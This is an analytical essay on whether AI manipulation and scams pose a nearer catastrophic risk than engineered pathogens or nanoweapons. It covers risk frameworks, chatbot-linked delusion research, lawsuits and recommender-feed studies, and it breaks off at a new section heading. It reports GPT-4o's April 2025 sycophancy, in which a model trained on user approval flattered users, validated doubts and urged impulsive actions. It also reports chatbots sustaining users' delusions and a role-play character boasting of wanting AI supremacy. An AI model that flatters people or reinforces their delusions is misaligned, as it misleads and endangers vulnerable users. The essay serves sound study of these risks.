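# AI manipulation and scams compared with biological and nanotechnology misuse: which is the nearer catastrophic risk

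## The claim and what it takes to test it

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how AI systems could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, a world war or the collapse of a civilisation. In the best-known scenario, a machine far more intelligent than people seizes power. In other scenarios, people stay in charge and the harm comes from how they use AI. Some of these involve weapons. An AI system might help a terrorist group make a new pathogen or, further off, help someone build weapons out of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Others involve AI's influence on belief, feeling and trust. Chatbots keep people company for hours at a time, recommender systems (the algorithms that choose and order what a user sees online) compete for attention, and fraudsters use AI to write letters and imitate voices. Some people think harm from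 this kind of influence will become catastrophic first, because influencing people is far easier than inventing such weapons.

An early form of the claim appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, in a reply to a software engineer's post about falling in love with a chatbot character. The host of *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, recalls first reading the engineer's post in January 2023, before GPT-4 came out. The reply said that manipulating humans into "wild actions" would be "much much much easier" than inventing nanotechnology or building von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that copy themselves. Its writer could imagine the world ending without any coordinated plan, because too many people "go crazy" under the influence of AI systems with superhuman emotional intelligence.

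The reader compared manipulation with nanotechnology and did not mention pathogens, which made the claim easier to defend. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI might make them more dangerous. It places bioweapons and cyberattacks in the near term and nanoweapons in the long term, because overcoming the manufacturing and physical barriers to nanoweapons may require a general acceleration of technology. The intermediate class begins about five years out, so "near" means roughly the next five years. If he is right, manipulation is very likely a nearer catastrophic risk than nanotechnology, but it is harder to show that it is nearer than engineered pathogens.

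### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Manipulating people is easier than making a new weapon of mass destruction.
2. What is easier will happen sooner.
3. Manipulation, fraud and the corruption of the signals by which people judge each other can do harm of catastrophic size.
4. Existing algorithms already show the pattern.

The premise that manipulation is easier compares building a finished weapon with changing a single mind. The fair comparison is with changing enough people's behaviour, by enough to do damage, and making the change last. Another reader in the same thread objected that brainwashing is a myth, since every regime that tried it had to fall back on force. That is too sweeping, but it is relevant because the risk depends on how much lasting change in behaviour persuasion can produce.

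How easy a harm is to cause also doesn't determine how soon it will happen. Somebody must want the harm, or profit from what causes it, and the defenders must fail to adapt. Ease can even count against the claim, because people have usually done the easy thing many times already, and societies have had practice in absorbing it, as they have with fraud. A hard thing that nobody has done yet needs to succeed only once. Manipulation already does harm, but this doesn't show that it will do catastrophic harm sooner than biological or nanotechnology misuse. The whole argument depends on the premise about the size of the harm, which has the least support.

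One participant in the thread thought that YouTube's recommendations already manipulated people in similar ways on a vastly larger scale. Another pointed out that a text generator can do damage without a goal of its own if somebody tunes it for controversy and spreads the output. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) write in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that when companies optimise their feeds for time spent and engagement (clicks, replies and shares), the feeds amplify emotionally charged material, much of it angry. If so, this is good evidence that an algorithm can influence people at scale without anyone intending the result. It is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because feeds have run for years without causing one. The premise about size still needs some reason to expect the harm to grow or compound.

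### Harm with and without a culprit

Scams and bioweapons are cases of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Drawing on earlier work on AI governance, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen distinguish misuse from accidents, in which a fault or oversight makes a system behave harmfully, and from structural risks, in which a system does harm by changing the environment around it. The LessWrong reader described a world that goes mad without anyone planning it, which is a structural risk, perhaps with some accidents mixed in.

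How often people misuse AI depends on how many want to cause a given harm, how many of them have the skill, and how much AI adds to that skill. Fraud is profitable, so it attracts many people. Very few want to kill on a mass scale with disease. Martin notes that even states have generally shown little interest in bioweapons because of their tactical limitations, though he is alarmed by the destruction rogue actors could cause. Structural harm needs a popular product and a business that earns money from its use. It does not depend on the number of willing and skilled offenders, and police cannot stop it with arrests.

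Evidence about one kind of case therefore does not necessarily apply to another. We can learn little about mass delusion from losses to fraud. Evidence that a feed makes its users angrier does not show that a hostile government could make them think or act as it wanted.

### How hard, how likely, how bad

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four: an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of its consequence. In the paper's example of the fourth use, a medical chatbot gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation. Two people can agree on every fact about fraud and pathogens and still disagree about which is the greater risk,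 because one means probability and the other means probability multiplied by consequence.

Difficulty, likelihood and severity need separate answers, and Martin's report shows how much the answers can differ. He scored each scenario for likelihood and for severity, meaning the chance that it ends in existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He grouped misinformation, addiction to AI companions, unemployment, unrest and the spread of cheap weapons under the heading "Decay". He judged decay highly plausible but rated its severity moderate to low because he found no clear path from diffuse harms to an existential catastrophe. He judged war moderately plausible and highly severe. He thought only one branch of decay, mass terror with widely available weapons, might be comparable to war.

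These ratings support the LessWrong reader's claim about likelihood but contradict the claim about the end of the world. They are weak evidence, because Martin says the scores rest on intuition and initial judgement, and his baseline is a world ten to twenty years away, well beyond the nearer term. He also treats persuasion tools as a wild card that is hard to analyse, since they could get people to act against their own interests without paying or forcing them.

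Judging severity requires a threshold above which a harm counts as a catastrophe. A threshold in deaths is the easiest to check, but it makes weapons more likely to qualify than scams, which cause financial loss far more often than death. A threshold in money puts all harms on one scale but requires putting a monetary value on lives. Manipulation has the strongest case for being catastrophic when the threshold is the loss of working institutions, such as courts, elections, banks and a trusted press, but there is no good measure of that loss. Surveys and laws on these risks use different thresholds, so two figures for "catastrophe" may not measure the same thing.

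Philosophers set a very high threshold for catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, counts only the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for instance by extinction or by a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His example of a costly cyberattack, the WannaCry attack on the United Kingdom's National Health Service, cost £92 million. A thousand such attacks would cost £92 billion, which would be a disaster for any health service but far short of the end of civilisation.

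### One blow or many

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how catastrophe could happen. The *decisive* hypothesis is that it comes as an abrupt, large-scale event, while the *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her decisive cases all involve a superintelligence, but the term fits an engineered pandemic well enough, since a single release could cause a great loss. If manipulation and fraud ever cause a catastrophe, they will more likely do so by accumulation.

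The mechanism has four steps. A disturbance begins in one place, then spreads through connected systems, as a trading error can set off automated responses across a market. Feedback amplifies it, for instance when one AI system uses another's flawed output as input. At some threshold the whole system changes abruptly, like a glass that holds under rising pressure and then shatters.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Distrust caused by years of manipulated media blocks attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

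In this story, a cyberattack triggers the catastrophe, and AI-assisted bioterrorism is already part of the background. Manipulation makes recovery fail, which is an important role but a good deal smaller than the one the LessWrong reader had in mind.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and points to COVID-19, which quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The example supports her claim about speed but does little to support her claim about permanence, since the economies and supply chains that the pandemic disrupted did not collapse for good. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor for early warning signs. That may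 be right, but she doesn't say what those signs would be or where the critical thresholds lie. Until somebody specifies them, a long period without collapse fits the hypothesis as well as a collapse would, so the hypothesis is hard to test.

Bales breaks a similar argument into three claims that can be tested separately: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact, and the result will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. By interaction, he means that two factors together do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. He argues that this can happen because some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with others. Disinformation, for example, leaves people with false beliefs and less trust in sound sources, which makes it hard for them to agree on what their society's problems are, let alone what to do about them.

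The step from there to existential catastrophe is speculative, as Bales says. He describes routes through extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, and AI takeover, but not through mass madness. He also deliberately sets aside most of the ways AI might help defenders, because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to find dangers but a poor way to rank them, and the claim about manipulation and weapons is a ranking.

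A more modest claim is that manipulation could contribute to a catastrophe without directly causing one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may pose no existential risk by itself but raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens the response to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use nuclear or biological weapons or to invent worse ones. They argue that recommender systems and disinformation work in the same way. A pandemic response depends on quarantine, masks and vaccination, which depend on public trust. False stories about COVID-19 spread widely on social media, and if the same happens in a deadlier pandemic, more people will die than otherwise would. Polarisation can also keep legislators from compromising to pass laws that would reduce the danger.

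AI manipulation can also be used to recruit attackers. In one of Martin's scenarios, terrorists use AI persuasion tools to recruit technically skilled people, who then help carry out attacks with advanced bioweapons. It would be odd to attribute the deaths to manipulation or biology alone, because the attacks used both.

### A worked example

The comparison depends heavily on these definitions, as this example shows. Risk A, which resembles large-scale fraud or manipulation, has a 50% chance each year of costing $50 billion. Risk B, which resembles an engineered pandemic, has a 1% chance each year of costing $10 trillion. These numbers are invented and don't estimate the real risks.

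A strikes every second year on average, and B once in a century. Over five years, if the years are independent, the chance of at least one strike is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, for A, and 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, for B. By likelihood it is no contest. The expected loss, probability times cost, points the other way:

- A: 0.5 × $50 billion = $25 billion a year
- B: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion a year

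Whether AI manipulation and scams or biological and nanotechnology misuse is the nearer catastrophic risk depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and on whether that harm must come from a single event or can add up over many.

| Catastrophe means a loss of at least | A, in one event | A, in total over five years | B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 97% | 97% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 0% | 81% | 5% |
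| $1 trillion | 0% | 0% | 5% |

If the threshold for a catastrophe is $10 billion, A is plainly nearer. At $100 billion, no single strike of A qualifies, so B is the nearer catastrophe, even though it will probably not happen in the next fifty years. If the threshold applies to the running total instead, A is nearer again, because two strikes in five years are enough to reach $100 billion. At $1 trillion, A does not qualify by either measure, because five strikes in five years total only $250 billion.

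This calculation only adds up the losses, but Kasirzadeh and Bales both argue that harms compound. If each strike of A weakens society so much that the next one costs twice as much, five strikes in a row cost $1.55 trillion. The chance of five in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%. This rate of compounding alone raises A's chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe from zero to not far below B's. Nobody has measured the rate for manipulation or fraud.

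B's lead in expected loss is also fragile. In the example, it disappears if B's yearly probability is 0.25% rather than 1%, and few people could say confidently which figure is closer to the truth for an event without precedent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a large enough loss justifies great effort at prevention even when its probability is very low. Arguments from tail risk, the small chance of an outcome far worse than the usual one, always depend most on the number with the least data behind it. A might have a tail as well, which the example leaves out by fixing A's loss at $50 billion.

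Finally, A could be a risk factor for B. If the distrust A causes raised B's yearly probability from 1% to 1.25%, the expected loss from B would grow by $25 billion a year, the same as A's direct cost. An analyst can count that increase under manipulation or under pandemics, but not under both.

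## Chatbots and delusion

The software engineer whose post drew the LessWrong reply about "wild actions" knew a lot about AI. He had worked in technology for more than a decade, ran a small startup, and had spent a few years on AI research and studying AI safety. He knew that large language models write by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next in a text, and he dismissed them as "stupid autocompletes". When Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed its LaMDA model was sentient, he thought Lemoine had lost his mind.

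### Several days with Charlotte

His own attachment began when a chatbot he was using as a tool gave a much better answer than he expected. He then tried Character.AI, where users create characters by describing them. His one-line prompt for "Charlotte" described an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine as capable as a person at nearly everything) that offered the ultimate girlfriend experience. He expected crude flirtation, but Charlotte's replies were philosophical and sarcastic. Charlotte never tired, fell silent or ended a conversation. He chatted for hours without a break, missed the character when he stopped, and enjoyed these talks more than talking to 99% of people.

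This was hard to reconcile with what he knew about autocomplete, so he found a theory that allowed both. In this theory, Charlotte was a character running on a computer, just as his own personality was a character running on a brain, and either both of them existed or neither did. He now credited every brilliant reply to Charlotte's personality and blamed every stupid one on the machinery. When the replies turned to whether it was ethical to keep Charlotte imprisoned for his entertainment, he felt guilty and answered that he had no access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He then planned to study how to build a model with a better memory and train it on their saved conversations, so that Charlotte could live on in it. He even imagined putting Charlotte in charge of a real AGI, as a last safeguard against the end of the world.

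It ended by luck when he restarted the conversation with the same prompt and the character this time boasted that it had found a potent way to manipulate human minds and wanted a world order of AI supremacy. He told Charlotte that it was not an AGI and proved it with an arithmetic problem that the model got wrong. Still in character, the chatbot replied that people commonly fall in love with an idea rather than the reality.

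One such report is enough to show that technical knowledge does not protect everyone, but not how often this happens or how much of it the chatbot caused. The engineer was depressed after a bad year and had just left a relationship. He also helped to create the character he fell for by regenerating weak replies until he got a good one. He was never psychotic. He knew throughout that he was talking to a machine, did nothing more extreme than make plans, and recovered within days.

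### How approval becomes flattery

Charlotte had such a hold on him in large part because of his own prompt. In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused a milder version of the same problem for everyone who used ChatGPT. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

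The cause lay in how the company trains its models. After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI gives it prompts, scores its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it. The balance between them matters a great deal. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. (The numbers are invented.)

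| Weight on accuracy / approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training favours candour with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery and accuracy still counts for half the score.

Something like this happened to GPT-4o. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

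OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, as people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It has since promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

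The episode is good evidence that a company can accidentally make a chatbot more manipulative. But it explains only a little of the harm that people attribute to GPT-4o, because the flawed update was live for less than a week and many of the alleged cases lasted months. The *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, traces the main group of lawsuits against OpenAI to GPT-4o as a product, which the company kept in service until February 2026.

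### More than a million people a week

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates. The groups overlap, so adding the figures together would count some people more than once.

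These estimates of distress among users don't show what caused it. Many people are psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The World Health Organization usually estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have the illness, nearly five times the number OpenAI flagged for psychosis and mania together. In United States government household surveys, a little over 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. At 1%, 8 million out of 800 million people would make a plan each year, and if planning typically lasted about eight weeks, 1.2 million would be planning in any one week.

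Both comparisons are rough. People with schizophrenia are not psychotic all the time, they may not mention their psychosis to a chatbot when they are, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the population. But OpenAI's figures do not show more illness than one would expect without chatbots. To detect an excess, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow the same people from before they started using them.

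False alarms could also account for much of the total. OpenAI admits that it has to tolerate them to catch enough of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, even a low error rate can produce a large share of the flagged cases. If the system wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 healthy users, it would produce 400,000 false cases a week, most of the 560,000. OpenAI does not publish the actual error rate.

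### Cause, amplifier or bystander

Psychiatrists have begun to look for cases in medical records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder for AI-related words, then read the matches by hand. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 patients, or 0.013% of all the patients in the study. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians record only what patients mention or what the clinicians think to ask about.

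The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, meaning that it made existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas. In six, it had become the object of the delusion. It was a catalyst in only three, setting off symptoms in someone previously healthy. Seventeen of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, a far larger share than among psychotic patients who used chatbots harmlessly. But 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so the high share of first episodes doesn't show that chatbots make healthy people ill. Early psychosis looks like a time of particular vulnerability, as Bergson and colleagues conclude.

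Of the study's 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against that model than it seems, because about 57% of the study period falls after the release, so 16 cases would be expected there even at a constant rate. By then, more people were also using chatbots and more doctors had heard of "AI psychosis". The study cannot separate these explanations from a fault in the model, and the researchers do not claim that it can.

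It is also hard to tell which came first, the illness or the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His delusions began before those evenings with the chatbot, which may well have helped to sustain them.

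An experiment could settle the matter, but no ethics board would let researchers try to make people delusional. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead studied the order of events in real conversations. Nineteen people who had gone through delusional episodes donated their chat logs, which contained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. Delusional messages from the chatbot greatly improved predictions of later delusional messages from the user, compared with predictions based only on the user's own earlier messages.

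In the statistical model, each delusional message pushes later messages towards delusion, and the push fades as the conversation moves on. After *n* turns its strength is β·e^(−λn), where β is the initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. A user's message pushes the chatbot hard (β = 5.68), but the effect halves in less than half a turn. The chatbot's push on the user starts weaker (β = 1.25) but lasts longer, and after about two turns it is the stronger of the two. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasts longest, with a half-life of about two and a half turns, and was the strongest influence over whole conversations. The user therefore tends to introduce the delusion, and the chatbot sustains it by staying consistent with what it has already written, which a safety test that looks at single replies would miss.

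The study's obvious weakness, which Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, is that order in time does not prove cause. A manic episode that deepens over an evening could make both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies stranger, with some of the replies changing first. Most of the logs also probably come from unusually bad cases, since the researchers recruited largely through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

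Chatbots could plausibly lead even rational users into delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. In the model, this user can still spiral into a false belief if the chatbot selects evidence to please them. Forcing the chatbot to be truthful does not solve the problem, because it can mislead by presenting only the true facts that support what the user already thinks.

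*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. The evidence does fall short of proof, but the medical records, the chat logs and the mechanism all make it seem likely that chatbots worsen delusions in some people who are already becoming ill. The evidence that they often make healthy people psychotic is much weaker.

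### What the courts have decided so far

Lawsuits may produce better evidence, because courts can order a company to hand over chat logs. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge granted a petition in February 2026 to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI in the California state courts, and stayed them until a trial judge took over. One was filed by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Raine broke the terms of service and had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. His family's lawyer replied that he had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

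Other suits concern harm to third parties. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. In April 2026 a federal judge let this suit proceed alongside a separate one by the mother's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the ruling, which depended on whether the two cases duplicated each other and did not decide whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

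The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes at length a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o persuaded him that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and shut it down, but according to the complaint an employee restored it the next day. Police later arrested him, and he faced charges that included communicating bomb threats. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for the time being and to give the woman's lawyers his chat logs.

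The number of cases is still growing. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the states' recently settled claims against Meta. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). In two of three private suits announced that week, the plaintiffs say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). None of the court orders described here settles whether a chatbot caused anyone's delusion.

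### From many tragedies to a breakdown

If the worst allegations are true, chatbots can drive some people to wild actions, but that is far from enough to establish a catastrophic risk. By early 2026, the Human Line Project, the support group through which Mehta and colleagues found many of their participants, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. Even if the real number were a thousand times larger, 300,000 people scattered over the world, each with a private delusion, would be a public health disaster, but courts, banks and power stations would keep operating. A society breaks down when too many people fail at once for others to cover for them, when they act together, or when the few who fail hold posts where one person can do great damage. The engineer's story is relevant to the last possibility because he hoped to help build the systems he worried about.

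The risk of many people having severe episodes at once depends on whether the episodes are independent. Suppose that each of 800 million users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe episode in a given week. If the episodes are independent, there will be about 8,000 a week, almost never varying by more than 300, and hospitals and police can plan for a steady load. Suppose instead that everyone relies on the same model, and that in one week out of 100 a bad update multiplies the risk by 100. The long-run average only doubles, to about 16,000 a week, but there are about 800,000 episodes in the bad week. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

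The April 2025 update shows that independence is a poor assumption. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's change to one model altered its behaviour towards all of them within two days. OpenAI wrote of the responsibility that comes with so many people "depending on a single system for guidance". Rival chatbots spread the risk somewhat, but less so if their makers also train on user approval.

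But nothing like mass madness followed that update. One reason may be that it was in place so briefly, since the delusions in the lawsuits typically took weeks or months to develop. Reliance on one model also lets a company reverse a harmful change for everyone quickly, but only if somebody notices the problem. A model that flattered its users slightly more subtly might please them for a year, and the approval ratings would count in its favour.

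Even then, the delusions would have to push people in the same direction. Those in the chat logs do resemble each other. Mehta and colleagues found that many users believed their chatbot was sentient or that they had discovered a grand pseudoscientific theory. People who each think they alone have made a great discovery are unlikely to form a movement. A shared belief that chatbots are conscious prisoners might unite people more easily. That belief led the engineer to start planning, but he gave it up within days, and he had planned to rescue only Charlotte.

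## Recommender feeds and mental health

Recommender feeds have had a mass audience for nearly two decades, compared with only a few years for chatbots. By 2021, 4.3 billion people had a social media account, and the average user spent about two and a half hours a day on these platforms, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). If an algorithm can do great damage by influencing people, some of that damage should be visible by now.

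The argument from feeds to catastrophe is that the posts that engage people most are often not good for them, so a fairly simple algorithm tuned for engagement already harms many people, and stronger AI with the same objective will harm more. Each step needs its own evidence, but much of the research measures the effect of social media as a whole, which includes friends, photographs and private messages as well as the algorithm that sorts the posts.

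### How a feed ranks posts

A feed always has more posts available than anyone will read. When a user opens the app, the software collects a pool of candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Twitter, now X, said in 2023 that its pool held about 1,500 posts. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, share it, reply to it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by their totals:

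score = w(like) × P(like) + w(repost) × P(repost) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. The table applies those weights to three posts. The probabilities are hypothetical, as are the user's ratings in the last column, which show how glad she is to have seen each post on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score | Her own rating |
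|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0.43 | +1 |
| A clear guide to a tax form she has to fill in | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.24 | +2 |
| An insult to the party she votes for | 1% | 2% | 10% | 1.38 | −2 |

The insult ranks first by a wide margin because she may well reply to it, and the formula counts an angry reply as a success. The guide, which she would have valued most, comes last. Twitter's code also subtracted 74 times the probability that the user would ask to see less of such material. If she did so for one insult in a hundred, the insult's score would fall to about 0.64, still the highest. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting her to be angry, just as training on users' approval led to flattery that nobody at OpenAI wanted.

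Real feeds do behave somewhat like this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for users with those they would have seen in chronological order, and asked them about both. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

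About 62% of the political tweets in the algorithm's selection expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. The algorithm increased the anger people saw, but most of it came from accounts they had chosen to follow. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. That reduced the angry and hostile material, though it may also have given people more of what they already agreed with.

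### Facebook before the feed

The best causal evidence that social media harms mental health comes from a time when Facebook had no ranked feed. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other American colleges in groups before admitting the general public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with students' answers to 17 consecutive waves of a national health survey.

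Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose that between two surveys the average score for poor mental health rises by 0.10 at colleges that have just got Facebook and by 0.02 at colleges still waiting for it. Whatever affects students everywhere, such as a bad economy, accounts for 0.02, and the remaining 0.08 is the estimated effect of Facebook. This works only if both groups of colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook. The researchers checked this assumption in several ways, for instance by comparing students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

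Researchers found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average. A change of this size would move a student with average mental health from being worse off than 50% of the original group to being worse off than about 53%.

No one could detect a change of that size in one student, but it adds up over a population. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that the effect is about 22% of the effect of losing one's job, and equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or 20 more students in every thousand. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics made them most prone to mental illness, and in that group diagnoses of depression and the use of antidepressants also rose. The effect grew with the length of exposure,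 at least over the first few years.

The harm probably came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority suffered more, and Facebook changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. The study found no significant evidence that the harm came from disruptive internet use, such as spending too many hours online.

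Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, after the college roll-out was over, so a ranking algorithm can have contributed little, if anything, to the effect. The study strongly supports the claim that a popular product can harm people without anyone intending it, but it is hardly any evidence that a recommender system did the harm, because these students were mostly looking up each other's profiles. As the researchers point out, the study also cannot show what later features did to people.

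### Paying people to leave

Researchers can measure a platform's effects more directly by taking it away from some people at random. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some users, chosen at random, to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The main comparison covered roughly 1,700 users. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

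The sample leaves out the people most attached to Facebook. As Braghieri and colleagues note, it includes only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month for $102. Those who wanted more money may have benefited more from Facebook or been more dependent on it, so the bias could go in either direction.

A much larger pair of experiments followed before the 2020 presidential election, with about 35,000 participants according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People* (2025). *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left it for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved them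 by 0.041. Either effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

Further analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The Instagram pattern fits a common worry about young women, but Allcott and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so the pattern needs a new test. All the participants were adults, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about teenagers.

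Participants in such experiments know they have left social media, and some may report feeling better because they think they should. The weeks before a bitter election may also be an unusually good time to leave. The experiments could also understate the benefit, since a person who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay. Deactivation removes everything at once, including the feed, notifications, photographs and arguments, so the experiments cannot show how much of an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, if any, comes from the ranking.

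### Changing only the order

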